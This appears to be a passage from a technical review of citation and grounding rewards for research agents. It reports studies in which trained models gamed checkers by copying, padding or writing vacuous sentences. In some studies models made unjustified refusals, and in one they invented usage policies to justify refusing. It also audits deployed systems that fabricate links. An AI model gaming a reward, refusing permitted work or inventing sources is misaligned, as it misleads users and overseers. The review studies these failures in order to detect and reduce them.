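Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, and a share $\rho$ of them are copied. Let $s_c$ be the pass rate of the copied sentences and $s_a$ that of the authored ones. The copied sentences then contribute $\rho s_c$ to the reward, and the authored ones contribute $(1-\rho)s_a$. Adding the two and collecting the terms with $\rho$ gives

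$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

As long as copied sentences pass more often than authored ones, replacing an authored sentence with a copied one raises the model's expected reward by $(s_c - s_a)/n$.

Before training, the open model Qwen3.5-9B had pass rates on ASQA of 95.8% for copied sentences and 84.7% for sentences it wrote itself. This gives $R = 0.847 + 0.111\rho$. An answer with two copied sentences out of ten would score about 0.87, and one with eight would score about 0.94, although the model's own sentences are equally reliable in both. On ELI5, where the passages contain less of the answer, the pass rates were 97.0% and 76.1%, so copying raises the reward almost twice as much as on ASQA.

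A better checker would not remove the incentive to copy, because copied sentences are less likely to contain errors. In RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people marked the unsupported parts, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves contained errors, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. The accuracy of copied sentences comes from the source, so rewarding them does not make the model's own statements more accurate.

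### Training on the share of supported sentences

The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth and instructed it to answer in its own words. They tried GRPO alone, with a KL penalty, and with a penalty for copying. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. In this case, the better answer was the one with more supported sentences.

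The table shows the results on ASQA. A vacuous sentence is one the checker accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. Correctness is the share of expected short answers that appear in the text.

| Training | Reward | Copy share (%) | Words | Vacuous (%) | Refusals (%) | Correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
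| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 44.9 | 60 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

Plain GRPO almost maximized the reward while making the answers much worse. Training raised the share of answers with no authored sentence from 15.4% to 81.0%. Copying alone cannot explain the whole increase in reward, because the formula gives an entirely copied answer only 95.8. The model must also have chosen safer sentences, which is easier when an answer has only 14 words.

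With Llama-3.1-8B, the same training instead reduced the copy share from 45.5% to 4.6%, and the model mostly wrote sentences such as "A film was made." These answers earned a reward of 99.8 but had a correctness of 0.5%. So a support reward favors whatever text the checker accepts most easily, which is not always copied text.

The KL penalty kept copying at its original level in Qwen3.5-9B, but the answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. With penalty strength $\beta$, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of an answer with reward $R$ by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$. At the value used here, $\beta = 0.04$, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer about 12 times more likely relative to another than it was originally. The penalty therefore does little to restrain shortcuts that the original model already takes fairly often. The team argues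 that a larger $\beta$ would only reduce the improvement along with the shortcuts, but did not test one.

The copy penalty subtracted 0.071 times the answer's copy share from the reward. The team chose 0.071 to match the difference in pass rates on the training questions, so that copying would no longer increase the reward. The model then refused 64.5% of the questions, usually by saying that the passages did not contain the answer. Since the average reward was 92.0, the checker must have accepted most of these refusals as supported. Many were unjustified. Across all models and datasets, a judge model found that the passages answered at least part of the question in 47.2% of the refusals after this training.

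Qwen3.5-9B was an extreme case, however. Two Llama models trained with the copy penalty refused only about 7% of questions on average across five datasets, though they wrote shorter answers than before.

The DPO runs show that support is hard to separate from copying. The model learned to copy more even when both answers in every training pair had nearly equal copy shares, probably because the better-supported answer also tends to stay closer to the passages in ways the five-word test does not detect. When authored sentences were ranked by similarity to their closest passage sentence, the checker passed 91.4% of the top third and 74.8% of the bottom third.

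### Authored-Sentence Credit

*Copying Is Not Grounding* proposes a different reward, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC). It gives a sentence credit only if the sentence passes three tests:

- Copying: less than half of the sentence lies in five-word matches with the passages.
- Vacuity: the checker does not accept the sentence from the question alone.
- Support: the checker accepts the sentence from the passages.

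If $p$ is the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence, a sentence that passes the first two tests earns

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right).$$

This is 0 for probabilities up to 0.5, about 0.58 at 0.75, 0.85 at 0.9, and 1 at certainty. The model therefore has a reason to write sentences that clearly follow from the passages rather than sentences that barely pass.

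Standard GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage $A_i$. ASC instead pools the sentences from all eight answers to a question and compares each sentence's credit with the pool's average. The table shows the difference for two answers to the question "How much storage capacity has Lake Orrin lost, and where?", assuming the checker is always certain.

| Answer | Sentence | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
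|---|---|---|---|
| A | Copied from the survey | +1 | −1 |
| A | "Lake Orrin has lost storage capacity." (vacuous) | +1 | −1 |
| A | Authored and supported | +1 | +1 |
| B | Authored and supported | −1 | +1 |
| B | Authored and supported | −1 | +1 |
| B | Authored but unsupported | −1 | −1 |

All three sentences in answer A are supported, so its reward is 1, while answer B's is 2/3. GRPO therefore reinforces the copied and vacuous sentences in answer A and discourages the two good ones in answer B. ASC gives credit only to the three good sentences, whichever answer they are in.

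GRPO would change the probability of some sentences in the original models' answers. Among these, it would reinforce 75.5% of the authored sentences that were supported and not vacuous, 72.0% of the copied sentences, 58.8% of the vacuous ones and 20.7% of the unsupported ones. GRPO discourages unsupported sentences fairly well but hardly distinguishes between copying and accurate writing.

A sentence that fails any test cannot have a positive advantage under ASC. But if every sentence in all eight answers fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. DR Tulu's negative rubrics have a similar weakness when all the rollouts copy from sources.

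### Results with other checkers and human annotators

The team trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on five datasets, three of which were not used in training. Gemma-4-31B, a judge model also not used in training, estimated how many authored sentences were unsupported. A held-out checker counted the supported authored sentences in each answer. The team also included in the comparison a simpler sentence-level support reward, similar to that of Huang and colleagues, that did not test for copying or vacuity.

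The table gives averages over the five datasets for two of the models.

| Model and training | Authored sentences unsupported (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, none | 4.7 | 2.2 | 28.1 | 4.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9 | 2.0 | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 79.7 |
| Sentence-level support reward | 3.1 | 2.2 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
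| ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 17.9 | 1.1 | 38.0 | 4.7 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 12.5 | 1.1 | 41.3 | 4.0 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 12.2 | 1.4 | 15.5 | 7.0 |
| Sentence-level support reward | 10.7 | 1.0 | 42.6 | 4.0 |
| ASC | 10.9 | 1.6 | 24.8 | 0.7 |

ASC's advantage is that the models also write more supported sentences of their own, though it does not always produce the lowest error rate. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median change was a 38% fall in the error rate and a 46% rise in the number of supported authored sentences. The number of unsupported authored sentences per answer fell in 16 of the 20.

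The evaluation's several measures changed in the same direction but gave different error rates. For Qwen3.5-9B on ELI5 before training, Gemma classed 6% of authored sentences as unsupported, while the held-out checkers MiniCheck-Flan-T5 and AlignScore rejected 29% and 10%, respectively. Gemma's figure is low partly because the team counted a sentence as an error only if Gemma rated it almost certain to be one. ASC raised the share of supported authored sentences in all 20 combinations under MiniCheck-Flan-T5 and in 19 under AlignScore. AlignScore is the more independent test because MiniCheck-Flan-T5 comes from the same family as the checker that provided the reward.

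Human annotators confirmed the improvement in one of the combinations. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they judged one random authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before ASC training and one from after it, without knowing which was which. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported, and 24.8% of the trained model's. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance ($p = 0.01$). The relative drop is 25%, smaller than the 38% measured with Gemma for this model and dataset, so the automated figures may overstate the benefit.

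Annotators did not clearly prefer ASC's answers to those of the original models. In 75 comparisons, they chose ASC's answer 22 times and the original 12 times, with 41 ties, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Two judge models also rated the answers about equally good. The other training methods did worse, since neither judge preferred any of them to the original models.

### Removing the tests one at a time

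To see what each part contributes, the team retrained Qwen3.5-9B with parts of ASC removed. These are averages over the five datasets.

| Version | Authored sentences unsupported (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share (%) | Vacuous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 13.3 |
| Without the copy test | 2.5 | 2.6 | 33.3 | 11.2 |
| Without the vacuity test | 4.0 | 2.9 | 21.3 | 19.1 |
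| Comparing answers instead of sentences | 4.0 | 3.3 | 25.1 | 18.3 |
| Full credit for any probability above 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 12.8 |

Without the copy test, the model copied more after training than before (33.3% compared with 28.1%), while its remaining authored sentences became slightly more accurate. This version would therefore seem better if judged only by its error rate. Removing the vacuity test had the largest effect on ExpertQA, where the error rate rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, because two runs of full ASC differed by 1.1 points on ASQA.

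### What the copy test misses

The copy test compares only the words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. If the model replaced the fifth and tenth words of the 14-word sentence about Lake Orrin, no run of five matching words would remain, and the whole sentence would pass the test.

The trained models did not appear to exploit this. They wrote fewer near-copies than the original models in 17 of the 20 combinations, and fewer of their authored sentences fell just below the threshold for copying. But training lasted only one pass through the questions, and the models might learn to exploit it with longer training.

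The test also counts the sentence as copied if the model changes 18% to 8%, so such mistakes do not affect the error rate for authored sentences. The team therefore also measured support across all sentences, and the unsupported share fell in 18 of the 20 combinations.

ASC's reward gives no credit for refusing when the passages don't contain the answer, and the trained models answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly refused. In those cases, the judge preferred the original refusal.

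The experiment also differs from a research agent's work. The answers were short and, as the prompt required, had no citations, so the results do not show how rewarding individual citations would affect a long report.

### The case for copying

ASC gives no credit for either an accurate quotation or an invented statement. This would be a poor rule for a legal report that must quote a statute or a medical report that must give an exact dose. *Copying Is Not Grounding* acknowledges that a plain support reward already suits applications that prefer quotation.

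Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* and train models to copy more. They argue that rewording a source lets a model introduce errors, while copied text is itself evidence that the answer is faithful to the source. They first compared six models on RAGTruth and found that the models that copied more hallucinated less.

They measured how much of an answer was copied and how long the copied pieces were. Coverage is the fraction of the answer's words that are copied. Density is the sum of the squared lengths of the copied pieces, divided by the number of words in the answer. In a 40-word answer, one copied passage of 20 words gives a coverage of 0.5 and a density of 10. Ten copied pairs of words give the same coverage but a density of 1.

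The researchers trained the model using 365 questions with accompanying passages. For each question, they generated three ordinary responses and three that copied heavily from the passages, then discarded any that were poorly supported, irrelevant or hard to read. A judge model ranked the rest, and they used DPO to train the model to prefer the best copying response. Where the correct answer was known, they added it to the preferred response and added wrong answers to the other copying responses.

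The passages in FaithEval contain deliberately false statements, and an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the passage. The test therefore measures how closely a model follows its source, even when the source is wrong. The trained Llama-3-8B scored 92.8%, compared with 80.2% for a competing method that used 18,000 training examples. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reproduce incorrect or biased material. This is a serious drawback for an agent that searches the open web.

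The method also helped when the passages were accurate, raising average accuracy across three models from 90.3% to 95.7%. It helped less when the answer required interpreting the passage than when the passage stated it directly. On medical questions where experts had readily agreed on what the evidence showed, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 86.9%. Where the experts had first disagreed, it rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and a second model's accuracy fell slightly.

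Not all of the gain came from copying. When Long and colleagues left out the added correct and wrong answers, accuracy often fell almost to that of the untrained model. When they instead removed the three answers that relied on copying and trained only on the ordinary ones, accuracy was also lower than with the full method, so the copied text probably contributed too.

Both projects found that copied text contains fewer unsupported statements. Long and colleagues also selected answers for relevance and readability, and their model typically wrote 126 words, of which 84% were copied. The other model was rewarded only for support, and its answers shrank to 14 words.

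A research agent could also put copied text in quotation marks. A program can then check the wording with a text search, and readers can see which words come from the source. Developers could score quotations with that search and apply a test like ASC's only to the rest of the report, though neither project tried this combination.

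## Whether a checker stays accurate once a model is trained against it

Developers usually measure a support checker's accuracy on text from models that never trained against it. During training, the model repeats whatever the checker accepts, so its text changes, and the checker's error rate can change too, even though the checker stays the same.

### A higher pass rate without better support

Suppose an agent writes 100 cited sentences, and the sources support 80 of them. The checker accepts 90% of the supported sentences and 20% of the unsupported ones, so 72 + 4 = 76 pass, including 4 that are unsupported. After training, the agent still writes 20 unsupported sentences, but they are now of kinds that the checker accepts 80% of the time. Now 72 + 16 = 88 pass, including 16 that are unsupported. The pass rate has risen by 12 percentage points, although the number of supported sentences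 hasn't changed.

A developer who still relied on the original error rates would overestimate how many sentences are supported. If $s$ of the 100 sentences are supported, those rates imply $0.9s + 0.2(100 - s) = 88$, so $s \approx 97$, but the true number is 80. The gap between the average rewards for good and bad citations has also shrunk from 0.7 to 0.1, so further training would do little to improve the citations.

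A checker can become less accurate without elaborate deception by the model. Verma's judge models caught nearly every unrelated court case but missed many of the wrong page numbers. A policy trained against such a judge would soon stop citing unrelated cases, and wrong page numbers would make up a growing share of its errors.

The same selection occurs when training goes well. In Roit and colleagues' news summaries, the classifier's pass rate rose only slightly more than the share that human raters found fully attributable. The gap between the two implies at least 37 false passes per 100 summaries before training and 38 after. But unattributable summaries fell from 73 to 43 per 100. If the classifier accepted every attributable summary, it accepted about 50% of the unattributable ones before training and 88% after. These estimates are rough because the raters saw only 100 articles.

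The number of false passes per 100 sentences is therefore a better guide to reward hacking than the false-pass rate, which can rise just because training has removed the errors that the checker could detect. The number per 100 sentences hardly changed in the summaries but quadrupled in the invented example.

### Over-optimization of reward models

Researchers studied this problem in general reward models before citation checkers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then optimized a policy against a small model and scored the results with the gold model. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and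 then fell.

If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{or} \quad R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The first formula applies to choosing the best of several answers and the second to reinforcement learning, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted separately for each method. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

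Larger reward models and more training data raised gold scores. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score that the policy could reach at a given distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Their data were preferences between answers to general instructions, so the fitted numbers do not apply to citations. But the rise and fall in gold scores is a good reason to evaluate checkpoints throughout training instead of keeping the last one.

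### Measuring false passes during training

The easiest test is to score the policy with a held-out checker. If the training checker's score rises and the held-out checker's does not, the policy has probably learned what the training checker accepts. Related models make similar mistakes, so the held-out checker should come from another model family. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judge models to check product labels, the errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.53 when the judges came from the same family and 0.34 when they came from different families. Changing families therefore reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reached the same conclusion with a different set of judges.

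Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked a judge's mistakes during training, though for rubrics rather than citations. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected.

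With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A test before training would have made GPT-4o-mini look better, since it agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria.

The measure is imperfect because a policy may satisfy the easy criteria first, so mistakes could make up more of the later credits even if the judge's error rate stayed constant. But a separate medical benchmark suggests that the harm was real. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy's score on that benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with GPT-OSS-120B it was still rising at the end of training. Each configuration was trained only once.

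Many of the judge's mistakes would also matter in citation checking. In 33% of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted text that met only one. In another 21%, the judge accepted text that was only on the right topic. These proportions hardly changed during training, so the policy led the judge to make more mistakes of every kind, rather than mostly one kind.

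Very few studies have made such measurements for citation checkers. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automated rewards. They suspect that tests on fixed outputs understate how many false passes a policy can exploit, but they found no direct measurements of this in reinforcement learning. Most of the training studies they reviewed were about mathematics. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* is meant to help developers choose a judge for a citation reward, and people reviewed all of its labels, but it also uses fixed outputs. The closest study is *Copying Is Not Grounding*, which used held-out checkers and human labels, but its answers had no citations and the labels measured the model's errors rather than the checker's.

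Benchmarks scored by different judges are a less direct test. Without the supervised stage, DR Tulu had a higher training reward but lower benchmark scores. The training judge's preferences may explain this, but Shao and colleagues also suggest other explanations. The benchmarks' rubrics came from different sources than the training rubrics, and when every rollout for a question is poor, the judge may choose among them by superficial features. Such a gap between reward and benchmark scores is therefore a reason to investigate the checker, but it does not measure the checker's error.

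### Training with a known true score

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose true score a program can compute, so it needs no human labels. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. The model explains each decision by citing the features that led to it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the program can find every minimal set of features that guarantees the decision. The true score is essentially the F1 (combined precision and recall) of the cited features.

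The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against this exact checker and against seven flawed ones. One flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to guarantee the decision. Suppose three features determine a decision and the model cites eight, including those three. This checker gives full marks, but precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.55.

Before training, the team also audited the checkers on explanations with known true scores. The audit measured selection error, the probability that a checker scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half. The table compares selection error with the true score after 150 training steps. The true score before training was 0.731. Where the last column lists two values, they come from separate runs.

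| Checker | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Tests only sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Tests only recall | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Tests only the decision, not the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Confuses some related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Lacks one of the rules | 0.023 or 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
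| Judge model | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency checker scored the trained model at 0.940, while its true score had fallen to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with extra features, which the checker ignores. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. Training against the recall checker, which also ignores extra features, had the same effect.

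The damage a checker does depends not only on its selection error but also on how many training steps are useful and whether it tends to score too high or too low. The checker that tested only the decision had the highest selection error, but nearly all rollouts soon got the decision right and earned equal rewards, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Optimistic checkers, which score explanations too high on average, did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones with the same selection error and share of useful steps. An optimistic checker can reward a bad habit that the policy can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly fails to reward good examples.

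Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. The sufficiency checker lowered the true score relative to exact training in all 10 runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of the original 0.22. They tested several explanations for the smaller drop, and none accounted for it. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

The result about padding carries over to citations fairly well. Checking all of a sentence's sources together has the same flaw as the sufficiency checker, because neither penalizes irrelevant additions. But that flaw is in the scoring rule, so the experiment is weaker evidence about checkers that misread sources. The run with a judge model is more relevant to those checkers, and it did no measurable harm. However, it was a single run, and the judge only had to identify which of ten features an explanation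 cited, which is much easier than deciding whether a long web page supports a sentence. An audit of a citation checker would also need human labels, since no program can compute the true answer.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A policy can only learn behavior that it already sometimes produces, so auditing the checker alone is not enough. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply the share of answers that contain a flaw by the probability that the judge accepts it.

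A policy is likely to exploit the flaw that is rewarded most often first, even if the judge is better at catching that flaw. Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per training step. If 0.1% of them cite an invented study and the judge accepts 90% of these, about 0.2 answers with this flaw are rewarded per step. If 5% cite a page on the right topic that lacks the fact, and the judge accepts half of these, 6.4 are rewarded.

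Lyu and colleagues tested this with judges of mathematical answers and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. In 12 of their main training runs, the policy learned to exploit a flaw in the judge. The product identified the first such flaw in all 12 runs, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in only 6. The policy exploited flaws only on hard questions, where a false pass is often the only reward in its group.

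The flaws were strings such as a lone bracket, which the policy almost never wrote on its own, so the researchers added them to its earlier training examples. Nearly correct citations would not have to be added, because they are already common in ordinary reports. The prediction also covers only the first flaw the policy adopts. In several runs, the policy later switched to another flaw that the judge accepted more often, so developers would have to repeat the audit during training.

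### Using several checkers or a stronger judge

Several checkers give less protection than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judge models from seven families on entailment questions with 100 human labels each. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18. On 5.1% of the questions all nine were wrong, and a majority vote was no better than the best single judge. Adding a second checker to the reward also has a cost, because the policy then trains against both and the second can no longer serve as a held-out test.

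A stronger judge helps more: GPT-OSS-120B wrongly gave credit about one seventh as many times as GPT-4o-mini. But it could not make up for what the rubric left out. When Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers without a rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of the questions. Even a perfect support checker would have the same limitation if the reward ignored padding or missing evidence.

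Strong judges can also fail in ways that a held-out judge misses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that do not. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge had similar accuracy on fixed outputs, but only the models trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from a separate, stronger judge. Those models had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and declare the refusal appropriate. This also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, and the problem became obvious only when people read the answers.

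### Refreshing the criteria and checking by hand

Developers can also change the reward as the policy changes. Shao and colleagues found that DR Tulu's evolving rubrics raised its average benchmark score by up to 2 points over fixed ones, and the gap widened during training. They did not measure false passes. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers fine-tuned a judge to reject strings that had fooled it. The average number of false passes during training fell from 655 to 42, but a new search found other strings that the fine-tuned versions accepted 9–31% of the time.

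Human spot checks are practical if their purpose is to detect a problem. In the example at the start of this section, the share of passing sentences that were wrong rose from 5% to 18%. If people labelled 200 passing sentences before training and 200 after, that rise would be about four standard errors, compared with about two if they labelled 50 of each. Guan's annotators took 31 seconds to check a claim against a cited passage, so 400 labels would take about three and a half hours.

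Correcting the reward by hand would take far more work. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment that alternated between a flawed checker and an exact one during training. To prevent a collapse, the researchers had to use the exact checker every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the text that triggered the flaw. People could not label citations at that rate in a run as large as DR Tulu's, but they could check a sample at each saved checkpoint and stop the run if false passes increase.

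## Whether cited sources exist: audits of deployed systems and rewards for existence

A program can check whether a cited source exists by opening the link or looking it up, so this part of a citation reward needs no support checker. The check can still be wrong when a real page is unreachable or an invented address leads to a working site.

### The link audit

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from two sets of answers. The first set came from ten commercial systems answering 100 research questions in Chinese and English, and the second from three systems answering questions from ExpertQA. The second set contained 168,021 links. Rao and colleagues report 53,090 links in the first set, but their counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger figure probably includes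 links from other systems in the same collection that they left out of the analysis.

Rao and colleagues' program requested each link from its server. It counted a link as non-resolving if the request timed out, failed to connect or returned an error code other than 403, which many sites send to automated visitors. The program then looked for each non-resolving link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. It counted links with a saved copy as stale and the rest as fabricated (they call these "hallucinated").

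Across the ten systems, 5 to 18% of links were non-resolving and 3 to 13% were fabricated. The table shows six of the systems.

| System | Links per question | Non-resolving (%) | Fabricated (%) | Stale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113.1 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41.2 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17.4 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
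| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o search preview | 3.9 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |

Together, the two research agents had a higher share of fabricated links than the eight ordinary models with search (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But Google's agent supplied 73% of the two agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower fabricated share than the average of the eight models. The audit therefore shows a problem with one product more than with research agents in general. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened, but they could not confirm this from outside.

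They also conclude that citing more sources does not make each citation more reliable, and that the relationship may even be inverse. The table supports the first claim but not the second, since GPT-4o fabricated a larger share of its four links per question than OpenAI's agent did of its 41. The ExpertQA results are mixed too. GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 links per question, and 8.5% did not resolve, compared with 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 10.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest failure rate, 9.4%, with 28.3 links per question.

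The ExpertQA links are weak evidence about whether models invent addresses, because the program took them from the source lists that the search tools returned, not from the text of the answers. A model cannot invent an address in a search tool's list, so failures there are more likely to come from outdated search indexes. Failure rates varied widely by subject. On medical questions, 17.4% of Claude's links were non-resolving, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

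### Errors in both directions

Gaps in the Wayback Machine can inflate the fabricated shares that Rao and colleagues report. If the archive never saved a page that has since disappeared, the audit counts a real page as fabricated, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Yet they give the archive's incompleteness as one reason to call these shares conservative lower bounds.

The size of this error depends on how much of the web the archive covers. The archive had saved copies for 65% of the non-resolving links from OpenAI's agent (6.6 out of 10.1). If it had saved 65% of the dead pages that the agent cited, all of the failed links could have been real, which would make the agent's true fabricated share zero. With the same coverage, about 8% of the links from Google's agent would be dead but real, and 10.5% would still be fabricated. The difference between the two agents is therefore more certain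 than either agent's fabricated share.

Four OpenAI models with search had a total of about 109 links that did not resolve, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues infer that the models invented every one. They may be right, but a fault in extracting the links could produce the same result. If extraction leaves a stray bracket at the end of an address, the address fails to open and has no saved copy, even if the model wrote it correctly.

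Other choices in the audit make the fabricated shares too low. Some sites return their home page when a requested page is missing, so an invented address there counts as live. The audit also never counted links that returned a 403 as failures. These made up 6.6% to 17.0% of the ExpertQA links, depending on the model, and most were from academic publishers.

Rao and colleagues opened 600 undecided links in a real browser to see where they led. The page appeared for 32%, and 11% were dead. The other 57% led to a paywall, a bot check or a similar barrier, and they count these as not dead because the site is running. A running site is weaker evidence that the source exists than a visible page is, since a publisher's bot check may appear for an invented address as well as for a real article.

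### Newer models

All ten systems in the main audit date from 2025 or earlier. In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues published tests of newer models in their own research agent. One of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed. The failure rate was between 1% and 3% for five Claude models, between 5% and 6% for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 16% and 19% for two open models.

These figures include blocked pages and timeouts, so the share of invented links is probably even lower. Invented links seem to have become less common since the 2025 audit, but the comparison is rough because Google's own research product may behave differently from a Gemini model inside another agent. Neither study covers models from the second half of 2026.

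Onweller and colleagues also varied how much the agent could search, from a limit of 2 tool calls to 150. At least 92% of links worked at every setting, but as the limit rose, the share of citations that passed the factual check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A reward for working links would have stayed almost constant despite this decline.

### What an invented link looks like

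In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked research agents to write literature surveys on topics for which experts had already published one. In a report on crowding in public transport, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a system that counts bus passengers from video images. The model cited a nonexistent page on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share papers, and gave it a plausible title and a nine-digit publication number. ResearchGate was also one of the sites that most often returned a 403 in the audit by Rao and colleagues, so their program might have set this link aside as blocked.

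In another example, OpenAI's agent credited "Kulkarni et al." with a method for training models to write database queries. The link opened a real paper that described the method, but Kulkarni was not one of its authors. Kulkarni had written a different paper on the same subject. This citation would pass every check of the link, but a reader who copied it would credit the wrong person.

*ReportBench* also compares each report's references with those that experts chose for the published survey. OpenAI's agent cited about 10 sources per report, of which 38.5% were in the survey, and Google's cited about 32, of which 14.5% were. Google's agent therefore cited about 22 more sources per report but found only about one more of the survey's references, roughly five compared with four. Sources missing from the survey may still be good.

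### Repairing links before the user sees them

Rao and colleagues turned their test into a small program called urlhealth, which a model can call while it writes. The program labels each URL live, dead, likely hallucinated, or unknown. Only when a URL returns a 404 error (page not found) does the program check the archive for a saved copy. It labels the URL dead if there is a copy and likely hallucinated if there isn't. It labels all other errors unknown.

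Three models answered 435 ExpertQA questions with this tool and could replace links over several rounds. The share of links that didn't resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The true improvement is probably smaller. In a separate breakdown of all the links the models proposed, 2.4% of GPT-5.1's were dead or likely hallucinated. Another 20% of the links from GPT-5.1 and Claude had unknown status, and if about a tenth of these were dead, as in the browser test, that would add roughly 2 percentage points. The starting figures also seem to come from the search tools' source lists. GPT-5.1 had 46.4 links per question in the main audit but only 11.1 in this experiment, so part of the drop may come from counting the links it chose instead of everything its search returned.

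A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were not live. For the stronger models, the experiment measured only whether links opened, so a model could have replaced a dead link in a sentence about Lake Orrin with the water board's home page, even if that page did not support the sentence.

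### Looking up citations in the agent's records

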